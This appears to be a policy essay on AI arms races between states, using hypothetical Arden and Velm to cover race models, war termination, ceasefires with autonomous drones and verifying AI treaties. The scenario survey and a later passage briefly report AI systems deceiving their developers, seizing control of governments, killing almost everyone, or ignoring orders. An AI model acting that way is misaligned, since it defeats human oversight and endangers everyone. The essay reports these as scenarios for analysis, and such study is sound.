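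Growth combined with better sensors and defences seems more dangerous than any single breakthrough. This combination would also take longer to build, unless an intelligence explosion shortened the work to months.

### Would a perfect strategist win?

Weisiger also argues more generally that even a perfect intelligence would often lose. Suppose Arden can attack through a northern or a southern pass, and Velm has enough troops to hold only one. If Velm's general chooses by tossing a coin, which game theorists call a mixed strategy, even the best strategist will run into the defenders half the time. Weisiger's historical example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. Had they noticed sooner, they might have cut off the advancing army. An AI system might have identified the plan with the best odds, but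 that plan could still have failed.

Speed also has limits, because defending troops spread out, take cover and give up ground to gain time. Even the best attack on a good defence therefore brings heavy losses. Winning battles may also not produce the political result the victor wants. The United States had ample military power in Iraq and Afghanistan but couldn't impose the governments it preferred. AI propaganda might even make occupation harder if people dismissed every message they disagreed with as machine-made.

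The argument is strongest against the idea that intelligence alone guarantees victory. It is weaker if Arden's hackers can read the Velm general's orders, because the coin toss then gives no protection. It also depends on Velm having time to adapt, which may not be the case if AI changes the balance within weeks. Weisiger accepts that the gains against countries without nuclear weapons could be large, and he doesn't claim to know how likely AGI is.

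He concludes that military AI will be destabilising only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it. Some leaders probably would. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants responded to the apparent arrival of AGI. Those who thought it gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the US government's normal procedures.

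### The "suicide region"

A state that believes second place is worthless may even deploy a system it thinks will probably do more harm than good. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, sets out the reasoning in a model with two identical states. V is the value of a safe AGI, π is the probability that it is safe, and I is the cost of deploying it. If it isn't safe, each state suffers a loss D, whichever of them deployed it. The state that comes second gets a share S of the prize. The expected payoffs are

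deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. But in a nuclear stand-off, a state can avoid the catastrophe by holding its fire, which is why fear of destruction deters it from attacking.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, each state would lose 200 in a catastrophe, deployment costs 10, and the system has a 60% chance of being safe. If the state that comes second gets none of the prize, deploying is worth 60 − 80 − 10 = −30 and coming second is worth −80. Arden therefore deploys, although it expects to be worse off than if nobody had. If the loss from a catastrophe were 2,000, deploying would be worth −750 and coming second −800, so deploying would still be better by 50. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes large enough to make a state deploy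 but too small to justify the risk. In this example it runs from about 17 to 150, and the larger loss raises the upper limit to 1,350.

Sharing the prize weakens the incentive, but only a large share removes it.

| Share for the second state | Value of deploying first | Value of coming second |
|---|---|---|
| None | −30 | −80 |
| 20% | −42 | −68 |
| 40% | −54 | −56 |
| 45% | −57 | −53 |

If the loser's share is above about 42% of the prize, each state would rather come second. If both hold back, nobody deploys and each gets zero, which is better than every figure in the table. Tan suggests a treaty that guarantees the loser a share, but Arden would have to trust Velm to hand over nearly half the prize after becoming dominant, which is the commitment problem again. Some sharing might happen without a treaty, since models leak and rivals copy them. Nuclear weapons would also let the second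 state protect what it already had. But a leak worth 20% of the prize wouldn't stop the race in this example.

Another assumption in the model is that Velm will deploy if Arden waits. Suppose instead that Arden thinks the probability of this is only r. Waiting is then worth −80r, so Arden deploys only if r is above 37.5%. If the catastrophe is worth −2,000, r must be above about 94%. When Arden is unsure whether Velm will deploy, a bigger disaster therefore makes Arden much more cautious.

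This helps explain why other models give more hopeful results. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that shared dangers could create conditions for cooperation. Tan responds to a similar result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) that states in their model choose whether to race, while states in his are already racing and expect each other to continue. Which model fits better depends on whether governments believe their rivals would stop racing if they stopped first.

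Overconfidence makes the race worse. If Arden thinks its own system is 60% likely to be safe but Velm's only 50%, its expected payoff from coming second falls to −100 and the advantage of deploying rises from 50 to 70. Under these beliefs, the worse Arden expects a catastrophe to be, the more reason it has to hurry. Tan concludes that unless a limited AI disaster led governments to change the rewards, it wouldn't slow the race and could even speed it up.

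### How the published scenarios end

Several groups have written fictional futures in which states compete over AI. Pavel and colleagues wrote eight for RAND, sorted by whether one or several actors develop AGI and by who benefits. The Centre for Future Generations wrote five, each with two endings. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, an American company finds signs that its best model is deceiving it, then keeps racing in one ending and slows down in the other.

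| End state | Pavel and colleagues | Centre for Future Generations | *AI 2027* | Is force used? | Do people keep control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States leads, alone or with allies | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads; The New '90s | None | Slowdown | No great-power war; a coup in China in *AI 2027* | Yes, but a small American committee holds much of it in *AI 2027* |
| China leads | Authoritarian Advantage | None | None | No war | Yes |
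| Rivals remain roughly balanced | Cold War 2; The Corked Bottle | Multipolar world; Unstable pause | None | Threats, and a blockade in Multipolar world | For the time being |
| Companies or non-state groups gain power over governments | The Wild Frontier | Silicon blackmail; Decentralised mayhem | None | Cyberattacks in some | Only partly |
| Many countries benefit | None | A bright winter; The agent economy; Licensed utopia | None | No war | Yes |
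| War breaks out | Mushroom Cloud Computing | Hot war | None | Yes | In Hot war, software makes many of the decisions |
| AI systems take over | The AGI Coup | The cognitive revolution; Loss of control | Race | Assassinations in Loss of control; biological weapons in *AI 2027* | No, or very little |

In these scenarios, no state comes out ahead by winning a major war. In the RAND report's two futures where the United States leads, it keeps advanced chips from its rivals and puts AI to use faster than they do. China wins by spreading its technology abroad while Americans struggle with unemployment and disinformation. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", war ends AGI development. In "Hot war", the United States is gaining the upper hand in a conflict over Taiwan when China strikes American data centres. The United States strikes Chinese data centres in return, and the scenario ends without a winner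 after it warns that it will treat any further attack as a nuclear first strike.

These futures can't show how likely any outcome is. Pavel and colleagues chose the most consequential outcomes rather than the most probable, and tested them in 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. Some details are already out of date. The Centre's "Plateau" scenario has AI progress stalling by late 2026, which hasn't happened.

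The stories are more useful for showing what a victory would require. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their first American success assumes developers can make AGI reliable, which researchers still dispute. Both endings of *AI 2027* start from the same rivalry with China. In one, the American company slows down and builds systems its overseers can control, and the United States comes out ahead. In the other, the company keeps racing, and the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a sham peace between the two countries, take control of both, and eventually kill almost everyone.

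## Why might the fighting be hard to stop?

"Hot war", the scenario in which the United States and China bomb each other's data centres, breaks off with a nuclear threat and no peace terms. Real wars usually need terms to end. Wagner (2000) points out in *Bargaining and War* that nearly all wars end because states agree to stop, rather than because one of them can no longer fight. He therefore treats fighting as part of the bargaining.

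### How battles bring the sides closer

In the earlier example, Arden and Velm each put their own chance of victory at 75%, so their demands added up to more than the prize. Battles can correct such beliefs. If losses bring Arden's estimate down to 65% and Velm's to 60%, and the cost of fighting on is still 0.2 each, their minimum demands fall to 0.45 and 0.40 and a deal becomes possible. At that cost, their two estimates only have to add up to 140% or less, so they can reach a deal without agreeing on the odds.

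During the Korean War, President Truman decided in 1950 to conquer North Korea, then dropped the idea after China intervened that autumn. The front settled into a stalemate in 1951, and by then both armies must have known roughly how strong the other was, but the war went on for two more years. The political scientist Slantchev notes that most wars last less than six months. That fits the idea that armies quickly learn each other's strength by fighting, but long wars like this one need another explanation.

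### Terms that nobody trusts

Dan Reiter argues in *How Wars End* (2009) that distrust makes wars hard to stop. A state that expects its enemy to break any settlement may ignore the costs of war and try to defeat that enemy completely, he writes in a summary for the website Rorotoko. This is the commitment problem again, arising during a war. In May 1940, as France was collapsing, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wanted to explore peace terms. Churchill refused because he expected Hitler to demand Britain's navy and colonies, which would leave it unable to resist further demands.

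By Reiter's count, about a quarter of wars between 1815 and 1992 ended with the victor annexing the loser or imposing a new regime. Neither the United States nor China could do that to the other without risking nuclear war, so a government that distrusted every settlement would have no safe way to finish the war. Reiter writes that a war may also stay limited because a state loses hope of winning, expects much heavier losses, captures something whose loss will weaken its enemy in future, or gets an outside power to guarantee the terms. Slantchev asks why states must fight before they can reach these solutions. He also doubts Reiter's account of the last 15 months of the Korean War, when only the return of prisoners was unresolved. Reiter thinks Washington feared that returning them all would strengthen the communist armies, but Slantchev knows of no evidence for this.

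### Leaders who can't afford to lose

Some leaders fight on because of what would happen to them personally if they lost. *War and Punishment* (Goemans, 2000) examines how leaders weigh their own fate after a war. Suppose a country would suffer losses of 20 if it settled now. If it fought on, it would have a 90% chance of losses of 60 and a 10% chance of winning with no losses, for an average loss of 54. The country should settle. But if its leader expects prison after any defeat, large or small, fighting on offers a 10% chance of avoiding prison and settling offers none.

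Goemans expects this gamble mainly from regimes that are neither democratic nor fully repressive, and Germany in the First World War is one of his cases. In early 1918 Germany had beaten Russia and could have sought peace in the west based on the pre-war borders. Its leaders attacked instead, and in November the Kaiser fled into exile. Small Wars Journal's *Exploring War Termination in the Russo-Ukraine War* (2025) similarly interprets President Putin's escalation after the setbacks of 2022, though outsiders can only guess what he fears. A leader who had told the public that second place in AI meant subjugation would also struggle to sign a truce that left the rival's programme running.

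Leaders may also start a war without deciding how it should end, which is the subject of Fred Iklé's *Every War Must End* (1971). Iklé, later a senior Pentagon official, describes how the Japanese navy's chief of staff told the emperor in 1941 that even a decisive naval victory wouldn't end a war with the United States (quoted in Bryen, 2019, *There is No New Thing Under the Sun*). The discussion then turned to when to attack. Iklé adds that once a war is going badly, a leader can't ask ministers for a frank debate about his own removal.

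American planners have neglected endings too. *Mastering the Endgame of War* (Tierney, 2014) describes war games from 2002 that stopped once the capture of key sites seemed inevitable. In another war game that year, a retired general playing the enemy sank 16 American warships. The organisers restored the fleet and changed the rules, so nobody explored how to end a war that began with a disaster. Tierney recommends planning backwards from the desired end state. Under that approach, Arden would have to decide before sabotaging a training run what Velm must do to make the attacks stop, and how to tell whether Velm had done it.

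Iklé's advice also counts against the mild warning attacks at the bottom of the MAIM escalation ladder. Arms Control Wonk's *Every War Must End* (2013) quotes his view that using force just to show resolve won't make a determined enemy back down.

### What an AI war would leave hidden

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes that the sides in a war between states over AI may be unable to commit to the terms that would end it, though the paper is mainly about how such a war might start. There seems to be little published work on how one would end. Goldstein's paper deals with war between people and AI systems, and mostly with its causes. The rest has to be inferred from other kinds of war.

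Fighting reveals less about each side's strength when the weapons are secret. Suppose Velm knows of 30 unrepaired flaws in Arden's networks and exploits five of them. Arden repairs those five, but it can't tell whether Velm has 25 left or none. If Velm reveals the others to prove its strength, Arden will repair them too, whereas tanks still work after the enemy has counted them. Even a generous peace offer is risky for Velm, because Arden may take it as a sign that the flaws have run out.

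Anything Arden does learn may soon be out of date. If Velm's models improve quickly, Arden can infer little from an attack it survived in March about what Velm could do in July. Both sides would learn more from missile and drone strikes on data centres, because they could see the damage and find out whose air defences worked. They might therefore learn the usual lessons from a war fought mainly with such weapons, but could fight for months mainly through computer networks without learning them.

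Arden may also be unable to tell when it has won. If it aims to erase every copy of Velm's model weights and its commandos find none at a suspected hiding place, the copies may not exist or may be somewhere else, so Arden can always justify another raid. The United States faced similar uncertainty over Iraq, where it distrusted Saddam Hussein's claim to have disarmed, invaded in 2003 and found no weapons of mass destruction. Arden could set itself the easier goal of destroying Velm's data centres, since the weights are useless without chips and a wrecked data centre is hard to hide.

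### A six-month truce

A truce might stop the attacks but let research continue. Suppose that when Arden and Velm agree to a truce, Arden's best model can handle tasks that take a human expert 16 hours, and Velm's can handle 8-hour tasks. If both figures double every four months, which is close to recent estimates for the best models, each will grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, in six months.

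| | Start of the truce | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Arden's model | 16 hours | 45 hours |
| Velm's model | 8 hours | 23 hours |
| Ratio | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Gap | 8 hours | 23 hours |
| Time by which Velm trails | 4 months | 4 months |

The ratio is unchanged, but the gap has nearly tripled. The ratio matters when the two models work directly against each other. If Arden's model looks for flaws in software that Velm's model is repairing, and both improve by the same factor, neither side may gain much.

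The gap matters when a job has a fixed length. Suppose that breaking into Velm's missile-warning network would take an expert 40 hours. Arden's model can do a job of that length after about 5.3 months, just before the truce ends, while Velm's needs about 9.3 months. Velm therefore has a reason to break the truce in the fifth month, and Arden has a reason to end it in the sixth. A wider gap means more jobs that only Arden's model can do. For any one job, though, Arden's advantage still lasts only four months, which may be too short to plan and carry out an operation. These task lengths also usually refer to jobs that a model completes half the time, and a general would probably want a higher success rate.

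Equal growth is also an assumption. If Arden's larger stock of chips let its figure double every three months while Velm's took five, Arden would lead by 64 hours to 18 after six months. But Velm might gain more from the truce if Arden's attacks had been slowing Velm's research. Neither government could see the other's progress clearly, so each might think the other was gaining more.

A similar problem arises in a small experiment, *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), in which 15 language models played 54 matches of a war game. Each side tries to destroy the other's base. A ceasefire bans attacks for three turns and increases the resources needed to build a nuclear bomb, but both players can keep mining uranium for one, and neither can see how much the other has. The models exchanged many diplomatic messages but almost never concluded a deal, and only one match ended in an agreed peace. The scoring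 may explain this better than distrust does, since a win is worth three points and a draw only one.

### Who can order the machines to stop?

An order to cease fire has to reach everyone and everything that is fighting. Arden's president can command the air force, but some of Arden's hacking may be done by contractors, volunteers or AI agents on rented servers in neutral countries. A ceasefire agreement would have to state which of them it covers and who is responsible for each.

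Even a loyal force may not believe an order to stop fighting. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, went on fighting in the Philippines until 1974 because he thought the leaflets announcing the end of the Second World War were a trick. He gave up only when his former commander came in person to relieve him of duty. Autonomous weapons have a similar problem. If a drone accepts any radio message telling it to stop, the enemy can forge one. Accepting only encrypted orders from its own side guards against this, but the drone still can't receive them while the enemy is jamming its radio. Destroying data centres could also cut the links that carry the order.

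A timer can shut down a weapon without a message from its owner. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. Most drones in flight would run out of power within hours even without a timer. A drone parked beside a road with its sensors on could wait for weeks, so it would need a timer that switched it off unless its owner renewed its orders. Commanders would dislike this, because an enemy could disable the drone by blocking the renewals.

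Cyber tools are harder to withdraw. Arden could give Velm a list of the places where it had hidden malicious software, much as armies hand over maps of minefields, but the list would reveal how Arden had got in. A country can also use the clean-up as leverage. In January 1973 the United States agreed to clear the mines it had laid off North Vietnam, then suspended the work in April, accusing Hanoi of breaking the peace agreement. Software that spreads by itself may be beyond its makers' control. NotPetya, which Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, was aimed at Ukraine in June 2017 but soon badly disrupted companies around the world. In such a case, a ceasefire might at best require the makers to publish everything that would help others block the program.

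### Accident or attack?

Some weapons will probably fire after the ceasefire begins. Suppose Velm has 1,000 autonomous drones along the front, and each has a 0.1% chance of firing by mistake on a given day. Arden should expect about one accidental shot a day, so a single shot is weak evidence of bad faith. Five or more in one day would happen by chance only about once in nine months, so Arden would have good reason to suspect an attack.

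This works only if the errors are independent. Velm's drones probably run the same software, so a faulty update could make dozens of them fire at once, which would look just like a coordinated attack. To tell the difference, Arden could check whether the drones mostly hit radars and headquarters, as a planned attack probably would, and whether Velm's other forces were moving. Velm could offer the drones' records, but it might have altered them, and unaltered records could reveal how the drones choose their targets. A rule agreed in advance would help, such as one requiring Velm to ground every drone of the same type within an hour of a breach. That would be a small sacrifice for Velm after an accident but a large one during an attack.

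### Which ceasefires last?

In *Peace Time*, Virginia Page Fortna found that strong ceasefire agreements markedly reduce the risk of another war. The terms that help include demilitarised zones, commissions to settle disputes, peacekeepers and guarantees from outside powers. She also found that states usually put more into agreements where peace is hardest to keep, so the benefit is unlikely to arise just because states sign strong agreements where peace would have lasted anyway. It remained after she allowed for how deadly and decisive the war had been. This is much better evidence than any wargame, although none of the wars she studied involved armies of autonomous weapons.

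Some of these terms would transfer easily. Good Authority explains that separating troops makes accidents less likely. A demilitarised zone wider than the drones' range would do the same for drones. A joint commission could examine the wreckage and records after a breach. These terms are harder to apply to computer networks, because an attacker can reach a hospital or a power station from anywhere. The two sides could declare networks such as those that control nuclear weapons off limits, but nothing would physically separate them. A war between the United States and China would also lack an obvious guarantor, since no third country is strong enough to protect either from the other.

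### How AI could shorten a war

Attacks on data centres might remove the reason for fighting. In the earlier model, Arden went to war if it expected its chance of victory to fall by more than about eight percentage points in a year. If the war has wrecked enough of Velm's training centres to cut the expected fall to five points, Arden can accept terms it would have refused before. This also partly answers Slantchev's question about why states have to fight first, since Velm would hardly have destroyed its own data centres to reassure Arden. The effect would fade as Velm rebuilt.

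AI might also help the sides agree on where the war is heading. Goemans and Slantchev argue, in a piece summarised in the University of Rochester's *The interpretation of information will determine Ukraine war*, that people pay too much attention to what politicians say and too little to the battlefield. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked several language models, at different points in the conflict between Iran and the United States, how it would end. The models revised their forecasts as the conflict went on, moving from quick diplomacy towards a stalemate that both sides would find too expensive. Two governments that consulted similar models might therefore reach similar views of the public facts, though secret information would still divide them.

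An AI mediator could in theory help governments find a deal without revealing their secrets to each other. *TASRA* (2023) proposes research on an online game in which an AI assistant suggests contracts to two people, and a contract takes effect only if both accept. In a war, each government could tell such a system the worst terms it would accept, and the system would announce only whether a deal was possible. Both governments would need to trust whoever built it, and both would have an incentive to exaggerate their demands. *TASRA* calls the wider idea of using AI to reduce the incentives for war "a long shot".

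Governments might also stop because they feared their own systems. If Arden rushed poorly tested agents into the war and they began to ignore orders, its leaders would have a reason to withdraw them whether or not they trusted Velm. They would be slower to halt research, because Velm might carry on. Tan's model gives some reason for doubt here too, because in it neither state holds back over a danger that both face no matter which of them takes the risk.

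An accident that hurt both countries could change the politics more suddenly. The tsunami of December 2004 devastated Aceh, where separatists had fought the Indonesian government for nearly 30 years, and the two sides signed a peace agreement the following August. They had been in contact before the disaster. The same tsunami struck Sri Lanka during a shaky ceasefire between the government and the Tamil Tigers. They quarrelled over how to share the aid, and by 2006 they were at war again.

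## Could a peace settlement on AI be verified?

A ceasefire would leave Arden and Velm with the technology they had fought over. To keep it from causing another war, they would have to agree on limits, and each would need a way to check that the other kept them. Nobody has yet verified an international limit on AI. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* notes that the US–China dialogue and incident channel have no verification or enforcement, and so aren't arms control. The evidence on whether verification would work comes from technical proposals and past attempts to disarm defeated countries.

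### What could a settlement limit?

The table ranks the main candidates by how easily an outsider could notice a breach, starting with the most visible.

| What the settlement limits | What a breach would involve | Visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held | Hiding thousands of chips with their power and cooling | High for large sites, low for small ones |
| Size of training runs | Using permitted chips for a forbidden task | Fair with inspectors on site, poor from outside |
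| Research | A small team working in secret | Low, unless somebody talks |
| Military uses | Changing the software in a weapon | Very low until the weapon fights |
| Possession of model weights | Keeping a copy on a drive | Almost none |

Limits on AI research would be easier to verify than limits on military uses because so few people can do the research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview them and keep track of where they work.

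Military limits are harder to check. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump and Xi reached an understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions, but that no written statement from their talks includes it. A written commitment still wouldn't be verifiable, because a software update could remove the human approval step from a drone without changing how the drone looks. Inspectors could more easily verify how many drones a country has.

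Velm could never prove that it had deleted every copy of a model's weights. MIRI's draft restricts further training of old models rather than requiring such proof, so Velm could go on running the models it already had. MIRI accepts that if existing models could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people run them, which would take more invasive checks. In 2025, models that capable seemed some way off. GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking results and its "High" rating for self-improvement suggest that they are now much closer.

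### How low should the limit be?

MIRI's draft limits the number of operations, or calculations, used to train a model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs above 10²². It also caps further training of an older model at 10²³. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps these figures. The ban is strict enough to rule out a model like China's DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared and monitored site.

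Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so small groups of chips are a minor worry. Larger hidden sites would get there much sooner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for AI agreements and examines how small a data centre must be to escape outside notice. The table lists its findings alongside MIRI's training times.

| Chips (H100s or equivalent) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | What an outsider might see |
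|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Cooling towers too big for the building; about 10 megawatts of power |
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | A very large site; about 100 megawatts |

Satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them. The 10,000 figure is based on a single analysis, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier spotted every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Velm would try to hide its site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that even 100,000 H100s could in principle run under the sea, though only in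 demanding conditions. Such a site would be hard to find once built, but much harder to hide during construction. A data centre in a mine would be easier to maintain than one under the sea.

So a site too small for satellites to spot could break MIRI's limit in less than two weeks. A single run of that size would probably produce a model well behind today's best, so it wouldn't be a disaster in itself. MIRI set the limit low to leave a margin for error. Two of the other proposals, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, ban only runs above 10²⁷ operations. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to complete a run that large, which gives spies and informants time to find it.

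But the looser limit would not stay safe for long. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train now would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in five years. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips, although that restriction is much harder to check than a limit on data centres.

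### Declaring and counting the chips

Verification would start with a declaration. MIRI's draft gives each government 120 days to list the location, type and number of chips in every cluster above the limit, with serial numbers where possible. Governments would then update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. But a government can list only the chips it knows about. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report even safety incidents. The US government would probably need new powers over American companies before it could make a reliable list.

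A war would make the list harder to check. If Velm says that a missile burned 40,000 of its chips, Arden will wonder whether Velm moved them out first. MIRI's draft treats broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, but a peace settlement would also need a rule for chips that nobody can find in the rubble.

Inspectors would next compare the list with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that about a million would remain unexplained after more work, and 1% of those would be enough for a site with 10,000 chips. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't establish where they are. Epoch AI has located about 15% of them, though it looked only for large sites.

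New chips are easier to follow because so few factories make them. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a declared site, which would stop any hidden stock from growing. Most of those factories are in Taiwan, whose status might be the most sensitive issue in the settlement. MIRI suggests copying the arrangement for inspecting Taiwan's nuclear sites. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect those sites under a three-way agreement with the United States.

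### Checking what the chips are doing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors might check a declared site without learning the developer's secrets. Suppose Velm declares that a data centre spent Tuesday answering questions with an old model. Meters record how much power the chips drew, and devices on the cables record the data passing between them. Inspectors pick a few minutes at random and rerun the work declared for those minutes on a small separate cluster that both countries guard. If the results match, Velm's account of those minutes was probably true. The inspectors then add up all the declared work, and if it explains only 70% of what the chips did that day, Velm has to account for the rest.

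The guarded cluster also protects Velm's secrets, because the weights go in and only a short answer such as "pass" comes out. Much of this system is still a proposal.

| Tool | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | In use | Unreliable for smaller sites |
| Sales and ownership records | In use | Smuggling and hidden owners |
| Spies, informants and interviews | Long used in arms control | Somebody has to talk |
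| Resident inspectors, cameras and seals | In use at nuclear sites, but not under any AI treaty | Intrusive and expensive |
| Security features in AI chips | On sale, but probably hackable | Older chips may need replacing |
| Meters and cable devices that check declared work | Proposal | Nobody has tested a full system against a determined state |
| Remote off-switches for chips | Proposal | An enemy might take control of them |

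Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade verification methods that rely on chips and attached devices until engineers make substantial progress. MIRI cites an estimate of two to five years to develop chip security that a capable state couldn't secretly defeat. Methods that rely on people could begin much sooner, but their effectiveness is uncertain.

In the meantime, inspectors could use greater access to do the job of tools that don't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspection can often do this. Inspectors who are always at a data centre can watch who changes the cables. Under MIRI's draft, the operator must also switch off any chips whose work inspectors can't verify. Constant monitoring is already familiar from nuclear sites, where the IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras.

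Countries that had just bombed each other's data centres would be reluctant to tell each other where all their data centres are. The United States and the Soviet Union did tell each other where their nuclear bases were, as Baker and colleagues point out, but neither had just attacked the other's bases.

### What happens after a suspected breach?

Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in steps: asking for an explanation, investigating the site, demanding more intrusive checks, ordering a temporary pause and then imposing partial penalties. MIRI's draft gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the dispute leads to a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, the government must let inspectors in within 24 hours. A site with 10,000 H100s could finish a banned training run before the explanation was due, though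 inspectors might still find the chips.

The more serious weakness is the voting rule. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look like an admission of guilt, but it wouldn't confirm the suspicion. The other side could then impose sanctions, accept the risk or, as a last resort, use force, which would mean a return to war.

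### The odds of finding one hidden site

Suppose Velm has 200 buildings that could hold a secret data centre, and one of them does. If inspectors visit 20 at random each year, they have a 10% chance of finding it in any one year and a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of finding it within five years. If they never visited the same building twice, the five-year chance would rise to 50%, but Velm could then move the chips into a building the inspectors had already cleared.

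Let G be what Velm gains if it gets away with cheating, L what it loses if inspectors catch it, and p the chance that they do. Cheating pays on average if

(1 − p) × G > p × L.

If the secret project takes one year, p is 10% and the penalty has to be more than nine times the gain to deter Velm. If it takes five years, p is 41% and a penalty about one and a half times the gain is enough. A settlement is therefore easier to enforce when cheating takes a long time.

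Intelligence helps far more than extra random visits. Suppose spies narrow the search to ten buildings, with an 80% chance that the site is among them. If inspectors visit all ten, plus ten others at random, their chance of finding the site that year is about 81%.

Informants help too. If 50 people work at the site and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Together with the random visits, this gives inspectors about a 95% chance of finding the site within five years. With only five workers, that chance would fall to 54%. The calculation assumes that each worker decides independently, but a government might silence all of them by threatening their families. MIRI's draft offers asylum to informants and their families for this reason.

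Random visits that find nothing are weak evidence that no hidden site exists. If Arden initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Velm has one, five years of such visits should lower its estimate only to about 37%. If none of the 50 workers reports anything in those five years either, the estimate should fall to about 5%.

### What happened when victors disarmed the losers

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, military aircraft or submarines. Allied inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 30,000 artillery pieces and millions of rifles. Because of German breaches, Allied troops stayed in the Cologne area a year longer than planned, which many Germans resented. The inspectors couldn't follow the German army abroad, and from the mid-1920s it trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, where it later also tested tanks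 and poison gas. The *Manchester Guardian* exposed some of this cooperation in December 1926, but the Allies still withdrew their inspectors the next month. By then they knew that Germany was cheating but had lost the will to do much about it. Velm could likewise use a data centre in a friendly country, so a settlement would have to cover chips abroad.

In November 1945, American soldiers in Japan broke up the country's cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles for research, and dumped some of them in Tokyo Bay. American investigators had already found that Japan's wartime work on an atomic bomb was small and nowhere near success. The cyclotrons couldn't have produced useful amounts of bomb material, and Japanese scientists had wanted them for biology and medicine. After American scientists protested, the secretary of war conceded that destroying them had been a mistake. Japan's physicists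 still had their knowledge, and the Riken institute in Tokyo had a new cyclotron by 1952. A victor that destroyed every large computer it found could do similar damage to medicine and weather forecasting, and AI researchers would still know how to start again.

Inspectors in Iraq achieved more than many governments believed. After the Gulf War of 1991 they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, and they oversaw the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions. For years they failed to establish the full extent of Iraq's biological weapons programme. In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected, and Iraq then admitted that it had produced biological weapons. The inspectors also couldn't confirm that Iraq had secretly destroyed much of its remaining stock in 1991, because Iraq had kept poor records. They left in 1998, returned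 in 2002 and had found no stockpiles when the invasion began in 2003. The occupiers found only old, degraded chemical munitions. Suspicion about Iraq's weapons had kept the country under sanctions for more than a decade and then led to the war.

Iraq's experience suggests that Velm should destroy its surplus chips in front of witnesses, and that Arden should say in advance what evidence would satisfy it. Inspections can also expose secrets. American intelligence used those in Iraq to eavesdrop on the country's leaders, which gave Iraq good reason to distrust the inspectors.

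### Victor's terms, mutual limits or a joint programme

A victor can demand more access than any equal would grant. For example, inspectors in Iraq had a legal right to go almost anywhere. Such terms are realistic only against a country that can't retaliate, so neither the United States nor China is likely to impose them on the other. The loser also has a strong incentive to cheat once the victor stops watching closely. If the victor keeps its own AI programme, nobody is left to restrain it, and the settlement could create the kind of dominance that frightened countries into fighting.

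Mutual limits give both sides something to lose if the inspections stop. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors kept permanent watch outside each other's missile factories. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections had earlier held up arms control for years, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote methods. Satellites are less useful for AI, so Arden and Velm would probably need inspectors from the start. Each would also be tempted to cheat if it thought a small secret lead could be decisive.

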